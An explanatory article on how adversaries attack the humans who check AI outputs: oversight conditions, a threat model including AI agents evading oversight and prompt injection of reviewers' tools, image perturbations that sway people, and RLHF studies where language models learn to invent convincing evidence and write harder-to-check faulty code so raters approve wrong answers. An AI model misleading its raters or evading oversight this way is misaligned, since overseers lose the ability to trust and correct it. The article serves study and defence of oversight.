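# When attackers target the people who check AI outputs

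## Why people check AI outputs, and how that check can be attacked

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor an AI system's outputs or actions, with the power to correct or stop them. Examples include a doctor who studies a retinal scan before accepting a computer's diagnosis, a volunteer who reads code from an AI agent before adding it to a software project, and a fact-checker who decides whether a claim flagged by software is false. All three are reviewers, meaning their judgement decides whether an output goes through.

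Organisations have people check AI outputs for several reasons. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) collects the usual ones: people may be better than software at weighing ethical considerations and social norms and at judging unusual cases, and a person and a machine together may outperform either alone. The paper treats reducing risk as the central aim. It also reports doubts that people check well, because they rely too heavily on machines that are usually right and, in other settings, override correct outputs. Ironically, developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and those same fallible experts then supervise them.

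Most of that debate concerns accidental errors that a tired or trusting person does not notice. An adversary is a person, a group or an AI agent that deliberately tries to make the check fail, and the reviewer is one of its possible targets.

### The claim that people are robust

The philosopher David Danks, then at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote about military AI's weakness to adversarial examples in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The article is undated, but its references end in 2018. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misjudges them. Small changes to an image's pixels can lead a classifier to label a turtle as a rifle, and a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car run a stop sign. Such attacks take work, because the tape has to be in exactly the right place, so one might hope that nobody will bother in everyday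 life. Danks rejects that hope for defence systems, where the other side has the time, the motive and often control of the terrain.

He argues that the attacks need not destabilise anything as long as armed forces keep humans in the loop (approving what the system does) or on the loop (watching, and able to step in). "Humans are typically unaffected by these attacks", he writes. Nobody mistakes the turtle for a rifle, and a driver who sees tape on a stop sign finds it annoying but still stops.

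Danks acknowledges that this has limits. Intelligence and surveillance systems collect far more data than people could review, so AI has to sift much of it without supervision. Having the software show its evidence helps only partly, because the sensor may have discarded the original image, or nobody may have time to look at it. He concludes that he is less worried about machines making bad decisions than about machines distorting commanders' understanding of events.

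So he already accepts that an adversary can mislead a person through a machine. He regards cases like the turtle picture as safe, but that picture fools the classifier and not the human because its makers tuned it against the classifier. It is little evidence of how people fare against material tuned to fool people, and an adversary who knows that a person will look has good reason to design for that person. Even the narrow claim about perception needs qualifying, since Elsayed and Mozer (2024) found in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that subtle changes meant to confuse computer vision can also sway people.

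### What a reviewer needs

Knowing what makes a check work helps show what an attacker could target. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. A driving instructor sitting beside a learner is an everyday example.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. A driving instructor, for example, has to see the road and realise that the learner has not noticed a cyclist. Someone overseeing an AI system needs to know what it is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is enough for the purpose.

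Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. The instructor has it through a second brake pedal. If that pedal is disconnected from the brakes, the instructor has only what the paper calls a pseudo-option, a control that seems to work but does not. How much power is needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report the problem.

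Self-control means being able to decide on a course of action and follow through. A driving instructor who has not slept for two days lacks it, even if the brakes work well. The paper's own example is monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help drifting off.

An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to do the job properly. An instructor who mainly wants to get home may let a risky manoeuvre pass. A racist who oversees university admissions could have all the necessary knowledge, power and self-control and use them to overturn high rankings for applicants of colour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which uses the same four conditions, adds that designers may not be able to prevent this, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

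All of this comes in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the context. Sterz and colleagues also argue that knowledge, power and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, an adversary who takes one of these away from a reviewer also removes the grounds for blaming that reviewer, even if the reviewer signed the approval. People seem to see their own responsibility in a similar way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of a drone crash, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This finding concerns how people see their own part and does not show how many faults they would catch.

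Ordinary work weakens these conditions even without an attacker. The 2024 paper lists exhaustion, time pressure, conflicting roles and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. When a system has worked well for a long time, it is rational for reviewers to turn their attention elsewhere. Nothing bad happens, and the inattention becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. Anchoring takes effect faster, as when a judge who sees a high risk score alongside a defendant's file becomes more alert to whatever in the file agrees with the score. An attacker could cause most of these problems on purpose by behaving well for a while, creating a deadline, or getting its own number in front of the reviewer first.

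### Oversight as a target

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) studies that enemy. Most of the team works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and two co-authors, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also worked on the 2024 paper about the four conditions. The paper starts with the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an adversary could interfere with a system. Human oversight exists to make an AI system safer, but it also adds to this surface. An adversary can attack the AI system, the channels between the system and its overseers, or the overseers themselves. The paper's possible adversaries include criminals seeking a ransom, foreign governments, and AI agents that try to evade oversight.

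The method is threat modelling, a routine exercise in software security. Analysts draw a diagram of who sends what to whom, list the assets worth protecting, and then work through a checklist of threats. Ditz and colleagues use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft with six categories. Their list of assets is unusual because it includes the four conditions of effective oversight alongside login details and user data. This makes a reviewer's knowledge or self-control something to defend, like a password.

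| Threat category | What the adversary does | Conditions of oversight at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Uses someone else's credentials or identity | Self-control |
| Tampering | Maliciously modifies a system | Knowledge |
| Repudiation | Carries out prohibited operations in a system | All four |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | None directly |
| Denial of service | Shuts out legitimate users | Knowledge, power |
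| Elevation of privilege | Gains more rights than it should have | Power |

Spoofing is paired with self-control because a reviewer who believes an order comes from senior management may follow it against their own judgement, and the impostor then controls what the reviewer does. This is a form of social engineering, which means manipulating people into actions that help an attacker.

An earlier version of the paper matched eleven kinds of attack to the four conditions. Eight threaten knowledge, five threaten power, three threaten self-control and two threaten intentions. These counts reflect how the authors drew up their list, not how often each attack happens. The emphasis on knowledge makes sense because much of what reviewers know about an AI system reaches them through other software. In the paper's eye clinic example, the doctor who oversees the diagnostic system depends on the scanner,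 the workstation that displays its results, what the patient says, instructions from the chief physician and official guidelines. She also uses the diagnostic system to reach a diagnosis, so she relies on the system she is supposed to check.

Ditz and colleagues single out "deceptive epistemic access" as worse than plain ignorance. In this condition, the system appears transparent but gives false explanations. A reviewer facing a black box at least knows that information is missing. An adversary can similarly mislead reviewers about their power over the system by blocking a command and sending back a fake confirmation.

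The authors derived their list of risks by reasoning, without experiments or incident counts. They offer it as a starting point and leave practitioners to estimate how easy each attack would be and how much damage it could do. They also propose protective measures, from encryption to staff training, whose effectiveness for oversight still needs testing.

### Four routes to a reviewer

STRIDE sorts attacks by what they do to a computer system. A coarser division into four routes covers most attacks and is more useful for understanding what happens to the person doing the checking.

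An adversary can deceive a reviewer's senses or judgement, so that a wrong item looks right or reads convincingly. This directly corrupts what the reviewer knows, and it is hard for the reviewer to notice because nothing seems to be missing.

Attackers can also corrupt the advice that reviewers rely on, so that they do not need to fool the reviewer directly. Reviewers usually consult a detection tool, an AI assistant or a colleague. One way to corrupt an AI system's advice is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material the system will read, in order to redirect it. Reviewers may then accept the bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much.

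Exhausting the reviewer's attention is a cruder attack. The adversary sends more alerts, claims or requests than anyone could examine carefully, and each one may be harmless on its own. The reviewer loses self-control first, then knowledge once they start to skim. If decisions have to be made quickly, the reviewer can lose power too, because a late veto has no effect.

The last route is social pressure. An attacker can act impatient, flatter or threaten the reviewer, invoke someone else's authority, or fake a crowd, for instance with sock puppets (false identities that make one party look like several independent people). Unlike with the other routes, the reviewer may suspect that something is wrong and approve the item anyway. Attackers can also combine routes, since a reviewer worn down by volume is presumably easier to hurry.

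Whichever route it takes, the adversary is after a false approval, a bad item that the reviewer accepts. (Some attacks in the German threat model disable the reviewer's equipment and never touch the reviewer's judgement. Those are problems for ordinary computer security.)

### Why an average catch rate does not measure security

The natural way to grade reviewers is by catch rate, the share of bad items they reject. If a reviewer has a catch rate of 95%, we can expect about five in every hundred accidental faults to get past. But the figure can be badly misleading for deliberate attacks, most simply because attackers can try again.

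Suppose the reviewer catches each attempt with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance of catching all of *k* attempts is *c* multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − *c*<sup>*k*</sup>

| Catch rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

If the reviewer catches 95% of attempts, the attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success by the fourteenth. To keep the risk over fifty attempts to 5%, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.9% of them. When an attempt takes almost no money or effort and the attacker needs only one success, the second and third columns of figures matter more than the first.

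An average catch rate also depends on the mix of items, and an adversary chooses the mix. If a reviewer always catches nineteen of twenty equally common kinds of fault and never catches the twentieth, the average is again 95%, but an adversary who finds out about the twentieth kind succeeds on every attempt. The measure that matters against such an adversary is the reviewer's lowest catch rate on any kind of item the adversary can find and produce. Testing the reviewer on a random sample of past mistakes will not reveal that rate. Catch rates should also be read alongside the number of good items the reviewer rejects, because anyone can reach 100% by rejecting everything.

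The assumption that attempts are independent can fail in either direction, because both reviewers and attackers learn. If each caught attempt halved the chance of a miss, starting from 5%, the attacker's total chance of success would stay just under 10% however many attempts they made. Catching an attempt may also let the reviewer ban whoever made it, which limits *k*. But rejections often come with reasons, which attackers can learn from. If the chance of a miss started at 5% and rose by five percentage points with every rejection, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 97% of the time, compared with 40% if the chance stayed at 5%. Both rates of learning are invented for illustration, but they show that the result depends heavily on who adapts faster, which a single figure for *c* leaves out. RAND drew a similar lesson from the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War,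 where it mattered how quickly each side could recognise and replace a device the enemy had beaten.

### What European law requires

The best-known legal duty to provide human oversight is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal class that takes in certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in some products that already fall under safety law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the wording as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge must be in a position to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

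- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the text names as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The article covers knowledge and power well. It addresses self-control only through automation bias, and awareness of that bias is a modest requirement, since people can know about it and still show it when they are busy. The article does not address intentions. It also has no provision on people who set out to mislead the overseers, although its reference to "reasonably foreseeable misuse" leaves some room to argue that it covers them.

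For remote biometric identification, the law also requires that nobody act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justify the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. They add that the two people may belong to the same organisation and that one of them may be the system's operator.

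How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each independently misses 5% of bad items, both will miss the same item once in 400 cases, and an attacker who makes fifty attempts has about a 12% chance of getting at least one bad item past both. If the second reviewer instead misses half of whatever the first one missed, the joint miss rate is 2.5%, and the attacker's chance over fifty attempts rises to 72%. This is called correlated failure, when two checks miss the same item more often than chance would predict. It could plausibly happen when two colleagues compare the same pair of faces after the same software has reported a match. The same arithmetic applies to a hybrid defence, in which people and AI tools check the same items or divide the checking between them.

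None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for the listed high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the regulation sets 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the duties were delayed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

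## Images altered to mislead machines that also sway people

Much of the confidence in human vision rests on images like Danks's turtle, which fools a classifier but no human. Since 2018, researchers in machine learning and psychology have tested whether that confidence is justified by showing altered images to volunteers and recording their answers.

### What makes an image adversarial

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image *x* and gives each possible label a probability. Researchers express its error as a number called the loss, *L*, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label *y* a low probability. An adversarial image is *x* + *δ*, where the change *δ* solves this problem:

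maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *f* is the classifier and *ε* limits the size of the change. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, since anyone can swap a picture of a cat for one of a dog. In the targeted version, the attacker picks a wrong label and looks for the *δ* that makes the classifier most confident in it. Someone with access to the classifier's internals can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the loss, take a small step, trim the result back to the limit and repeat.

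The bars around *δ* stand for a measure of size, and two measures are common. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, so *ε* = 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 means no value changes by more than two steps. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this norm allows some pixels to change a lot if the others hardly change.

This definition does not require the change to be invisible, or people to disagree with the machine. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that if either were required, no image could be adversarial for a person. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered image. This assumes that *δ* is too small to turn the image into a picture of something else, an assumption that is harder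 to defend for some of the later results.

### Why a change made for one model might affect a person

Nobody can read a brain's internals to calculate the change *δ* that would best mislead it. Attackers face the same problem with any model they cannot inspect, so they build the change on a model they do have and hope that it transfers. It often does. Changes made for one network can fool networks with a different structure or different training data, and even decision trees, which work on a different principle. A change is more likely to transfer if it was built to fool several models at once.

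Changes that fool one model can also fool others, probably because models trained on photographs rely on many of the same statistical regularities. A change that adds something typical of the wrong class transfers to other models, but one that only exploits a quirk of a single model doesn't. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the changes that transfer best sometimes start to look meaningful. For example, a cat picture altered so that models would call it a computer had features that looked computer-like to people too. If a change contains real information about the wrong class, human vision might pick some of it up.

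*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) discusses a theoretical argument that any classifier that generalises imperfectly to ordinary image corruption must have adversarial examples. People misclassify things, so they would have adversarial examples too. But it does not follow that the same images fool people and networks, and only experiments can settle that.

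### Images shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues designed their image changes to fool ten networks at once. They added a filter that imitates the eye, which sees sharply in the centre and coarsely towards the edge, so that the attack could not depend on detail people can't see. For the main test they kept only images that fooled all ten networks. They limited the changes to *ε* = 32, which was large enough for people to notice but too small to alter how someone with unlimited time would label the image.

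The 38 participants sat in a dimly lit room, 61 centimetres from a fast monitor. Each trial showed a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a mask of ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The alterations to cat pictures pushed the networks towards "dog".

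The team showed the pictures so briefly for two reasons. People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered pictures, so the error rate can reveal a small effect that near-perfect scores would hide. Brief displays also leave little time for later stages of the visual system to send feedback to earlier ones. The networks in the study had no such feedback, so limiting it in people made the comparison closer.

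More errors alone would prove little, because any noise makes a picture harder to read. The researchers therefore made control images by flipping the noise upside down before adding it, which kept its amount and statistics the same but meant it no longer lined up with the object. On two networks not used to build the images, the attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped noise changed at most 1.5% of answers.

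People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues, who present the same data as their first experiment, report a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. Accuracy was lower on the adversarial pictures in only 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair of categories they were tested on.

In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, a participant choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog". In all three groups, people picked the targeted label more than half the time, so the alteration steered their answers as well as degrading the picture. This bias was statistically reliable among quick answers but not among slow ones.

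Elsayed and colleagues found that their images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look. They offered two explanations, which have very different consequences for a reviewer. Feedback in the brain may make people fundamentally more robust once they have time, or people may still be vulnerable to changes that simple feed-forward networks are poor at finding.

### Pairs of images with no time limit

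Veerabadran and colleagues first repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit. Participants still made more errors on adversarial pictures (13.5%) than on controls (8.9%). The team did not treat this as proof of shared perception, since a change as large as *ε* = 32 might cover the part of the picture that distinguishes a cat from a dog. They then designed a task that could detect much weaker influences.

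Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side until they chose one. Both showed the same original object, so it could not guide the choice. The changes were between 2 and 16 steps on the 255-step scale. Nearly 400 people took part online in each of three experiments, which included occasional trials with an obvious answer to screen out anyone who was not paying attention.

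| Object in the photograph | The two versions | Question | Choices matching the networks, above the 50% expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | One altered towards "cat", one away from it | Which is more cat-like? | 3–5 points |
| Something other than a cat | One altered towards "cat", one with the same change mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 5–7 points |
| Neither a cat nor a truck | One altered towards "cat", one towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks, which is more truck-like? | 5–7 points |

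The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and cats stand in for several categories. Each design helps make up for a weakness in another. In the first, the alteration might only have sharpened or blurred the cat. Mirroring the change keeps its statistics constant, but one version can still look more distorted than the other. The third design is the most convincing because people chose differently from the same pair depending on the question. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture cannot explain that difference.

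The bias grew with the size of the change, but even two steps were enough to produce it. At that size, participants in the third experiment chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to build the images. If the hidden signal determined some choices and a coin toss determined the rest, the signal would account for about 4% of the participants' choices and 71% of the network's.

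The experiments show that the altered images measurably swayed people's judgement. But in their plain-language account of this study, Elsayed and Mozer report that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. When people classified single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

The evidence suggests that shape features produce the effect. The team compared convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches, with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly and rely somewhat more on shape. Changes generated with either kind of network swayed people, but participants choosing between the two clearly tended to pick the self-attention version as the better example of the target class. The self-attention changes contained more edges, often along contours already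 in the picture, and people preferred a version more when its change had more edges than the other's.

That last correlation was only 0.16, so edges account for a small part of the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical structure in natural images. They also worry that, because software can produce such changes automatically, a weak effect on each person could add up over a population. They left open whether a change could make a politician's face look more trustworthy, and not just more cat-like.

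### Predicting a machine's mistake

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could work out how a machine had labeled images that were not designed with human vision in mind. In most of the eight experiments, they told volunteers that the machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess what those answers were.

The first experiment used 48 synthetic patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. They still tended to pick it when the alternative was the machine's second-ranked label, which was "pretzel" for the blob. Other experiments used images resembling television static, handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and rendered objects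 with misleading textures. In every one, more than 80% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

People can predict a machine's error without sharing it, so this result doesn't show that they see what the machine sees. A person can correctly read a doctored speed sign as 45 and still work out that a car's software will read it as 75. In the digit experiment, the researchers removed the original digit as an option, so the volunteers had to set aside what they actually saw. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it is one. People can distinguish between resembling a dog and appearing to be one, whereas a classifier must pick whichever of its labels fits best.

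Being able to predict the software's mistakes could even help reviewers catch an attack, for example when they notice odd marks on a sign and can guess what those marks would make the software report.

One of the eight experiments complicates this distinction. It left the machine out of the instructions and asked people directly what each synthetic pattern was, and 90% of them still agreed with the network more often than chance. However, they had to choose from 48 labels and could not answer that the pattern was nothing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives its participants a "Cannot tell" button because a forced choice without one mixes recognition with lucky guesses.

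The agreement between people and machines may also be weaker than it first appears. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement varied greatly between people and between images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and the answers people could choose from. So these experiments don't show that people share machines' errors or can reliably foresee them.

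### Larger effects from hardened models

The results so far suggest that adversarial changes to images affect people only slightly. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) gives a reason to think the effect could be larger. The team used networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while it learns so that small changes no longer mislead it. Misleading such a network takes a larger and more meaningful change, and the team suspected that this kind of change might also mislead people.

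The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask, then chose among nine animal categories. Changes designed on ordinary networks barely affected their answers. With changes of the same size designed on hardened networks, participants chose an animal other than the original about 90% of the time. When the team targeted a particular wrong animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The lack of a "cannot tell" option matters less for this result, because guessing could not produce a figure that high.

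Showing the pictures for between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the effect. This supports the second explanation from 2018, that people have weak points which ordinary networks do not find. It does not show that the effect would persist if people looked at the pictures for a minute.

"Small" also needs some care. The paper allows a change of 30 units, measured by the Euclidean norm, when two typical photographs are about 130 units apart. Random noise of 30 units does not stop people from recognising objects. But a change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each picture, would move every value by about 20 steps out of 255. That is more than the largest change in the paired-image experiments, and the attacker is free to concentrate the change where it has the most effect. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan and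 colleagues (2020) likewise found that changing a perceived category took far more noise for primates than for artificial networks.

When the alterations are this large, it is unclear whether anybody was fooled. If nearly everyone sees a bird in an altered picture of a dog, it may now be a picture of a bird. This is a problem for vision research, which usually treats human labels as the truth. But a reviewer who treats an image as evidence has to judge what was in front of the camera. If it was a dog and the reviewer reports a bird, the reviewer is wrong, whatever the altered image now depicts.

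Later work treats hardening as useful for finding these weak points, but not as a guarantee of human-like vision. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tests models of the brain fitted to scans of people looking at natural scenes. It reports that tiny targeted changes reveal brain-like patterns in hardened models but not in standard ones. This result concerns predicted brain activity, not what people say they see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) cautions, as its title indicates, that a hardened model does not necessarily categorize images as people do. Gaziv and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when their most heavily hardened network was less effective at swaying people than a moderately hardened one.

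### From volunteers to working analysts

None of these participants was doing work like a radiologist's or a satellite-image analyst's. The paired-image studies measured a bias in choices that felt arbitrary, and neither choice contradicted what the photograph obviously showed. To approve a false image, an analyst would have to misread it confidently enough to act. Analysts can also zoom in, return to the image later, compare it with an earlier picture of the same site or ask for another source. To defeat those checks, an attacker would have to alter several images consistently, or alter something else, such as the explanation that software displays beside the image.

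Laboratory experiments resemble analysts' work when the image is ambiguous. The 2018 participants who had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog had no other basis for choosing, and the hidden change swayed their answers. An expert might be in a similar position when a faint shadow on a scan or a blurred shape under camouflage netting has two plausible readings and a form requires one of them. If adversarial changes affect analysts at all, they are likely to do so on borderline images. Even a small effect per image could be useful to an attacker who can alter thousands of them.

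Ordinary handling of the image files may not remove the alterations either. Veerabadran and colleagues designed theirs to survive rotation, rescaling and shifting because their participants viewed the images on different screens and from different distances.

An experiment could settle much of this. Trained analysts would do their normal task with their usual equipment, time and background information. The correct answer for each image would be known from evidence other than the image, such as a biopsy or a site visit. The researchers would randomly assign each image to appear unaltered, with an adversarial change built on hardened models, or with a control change of the same size. Analysts would state their confidence and could answer that they cannot tell. The main result would be how many more false approvals the adversarial versions produce than the controls. Repeating the test with less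 time and no background information would show how much the usual time and information each protect against errors.

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* gave mammograms, some of them adversarial, to five specialists, four of whom had between 7 and 14 years of experience. It asked them whether each image was real. This tests whether experts can spot a fake when they know there may be one. The study did not ask for a diagnosis, although radiologists ordinarily read mammograms to look for cancer.

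In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists read the same 720 examinations with their preferred equipment and techniques, and judged each breast malignant or not. The researchers blurred each examination by a different amount for each reader. The blur was not adversarial, but replacing it with adversarial and control changes would come close to the experiment described above.

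Such a study would have to be larger, though. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts were malignant, so the ten radiologists made only 620 readings of cancers in total. Suppose readers normally detect 80% of cancers and an attack lowers this to 75%, a drop similar in size to the effects in the 2018 experiment. A simple comparison would need roughly 1,100 readings of cancers with the adversarial change, and as many with the control, to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. It would probably need more, because repeated readings of the same image are not fully independent.

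## Raters who approve wrong answers from language models

Chatbot developers also pay people to compare or grade a language model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what those people liked. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can put raters in much the same position as people under attack, even when everyone involved means well. Raters sometimes approve wrong answers, and training then makes such answers more common.

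### How ratings train a model

Raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Asking people about every answer a model writes would cost too much, so developers use these choices to build a reward model, a second program that predicts what raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*. A standard formula turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into the chance that a rater prefers A:

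1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))</sup>)

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A is two points ahead. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices raters made. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

Correctness matters in that cycle only as far as raters recognise it and the reward model picks up on what they recognised. Raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis, according to the overview in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), and much of the measured gain from training on preferences comes from longer answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs,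 and that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

Repetition makes the problem worse, as it does with a persistent attacker, because a training run involves thousands of attempts. The reward model that scores them usually stays fixed during the run, so repeated failures do not make it stricter. Training makes wrong answers rarer if they score badly but not if they score well, even when nobody intends to deceive.

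### How approval can rise without accuracy

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that raters judge 100 answers before training and 100 after it, and that 50 are correct each time.

| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong answers approved | 15 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Approval | 60% | 70% |
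| False approvals, as a share of wrong answers | 30% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of approved ones | 25% | 36% |

The model is no better at the task, but the raters' catch rate has dropped from 70% to 50%, so a developer who tracks only approval would report an improvement of ten percentage points. Anyone who relies on approved answers is worse off, because more than a third of those answers are now wrong. To notice this, the developer would need an answer key from another source, and developers often use raters because they don't have one.

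### An experiment with real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks that do have an answer key. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a set problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Both models were small even for 2024.

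The 35 raters for question answering came from the freelancing site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

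The team trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, built from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other used a general reward model, built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. The team had too few ratings of programs, so it scored them automatically, based on the kind of simple tests that raters tended to write. Real people gave all the verdicts in the results.

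| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the model's accuracy. Wen and colleagues plot the change and write that training "barely increases correctness", while *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points under the general reward. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The figures for false approvals cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise.

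Carelessness does not seem to explain it either. Raters used their full three minutes on the passages in both conditions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of raters made more mistakes on the trained model's output.

The raters' comments suggest how training changed the outputs. The question-answering model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from one option to the other. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments stayed on one side. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. In one pair of faulty programs, the untrained model's version passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's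 version passed only 32.6%. Raters found the fault in the first by reading it. They could not follow the second, so they wrote three tests, and it passed all three.

The team also trained models directly on the answer key. Accuracy then rose, and false approvals increased much less than under the imperfect rewards, so the flawed reward was probably the cause rather than further training in general. Software that inspects a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing in this study.

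### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise serious doubts about these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reran the question-answering training with the published code and found that the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o classified the remaining text as insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of the examples. The reward models did not receive the passage at all.

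Under those conditions the model could seldom work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could improve little except how persuasive the argument sounded. The critics then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model that could process all of it, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened text, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

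*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and would also cut them. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They still call the misleading behaviour unintended but accept that people could define "unintended" differently.

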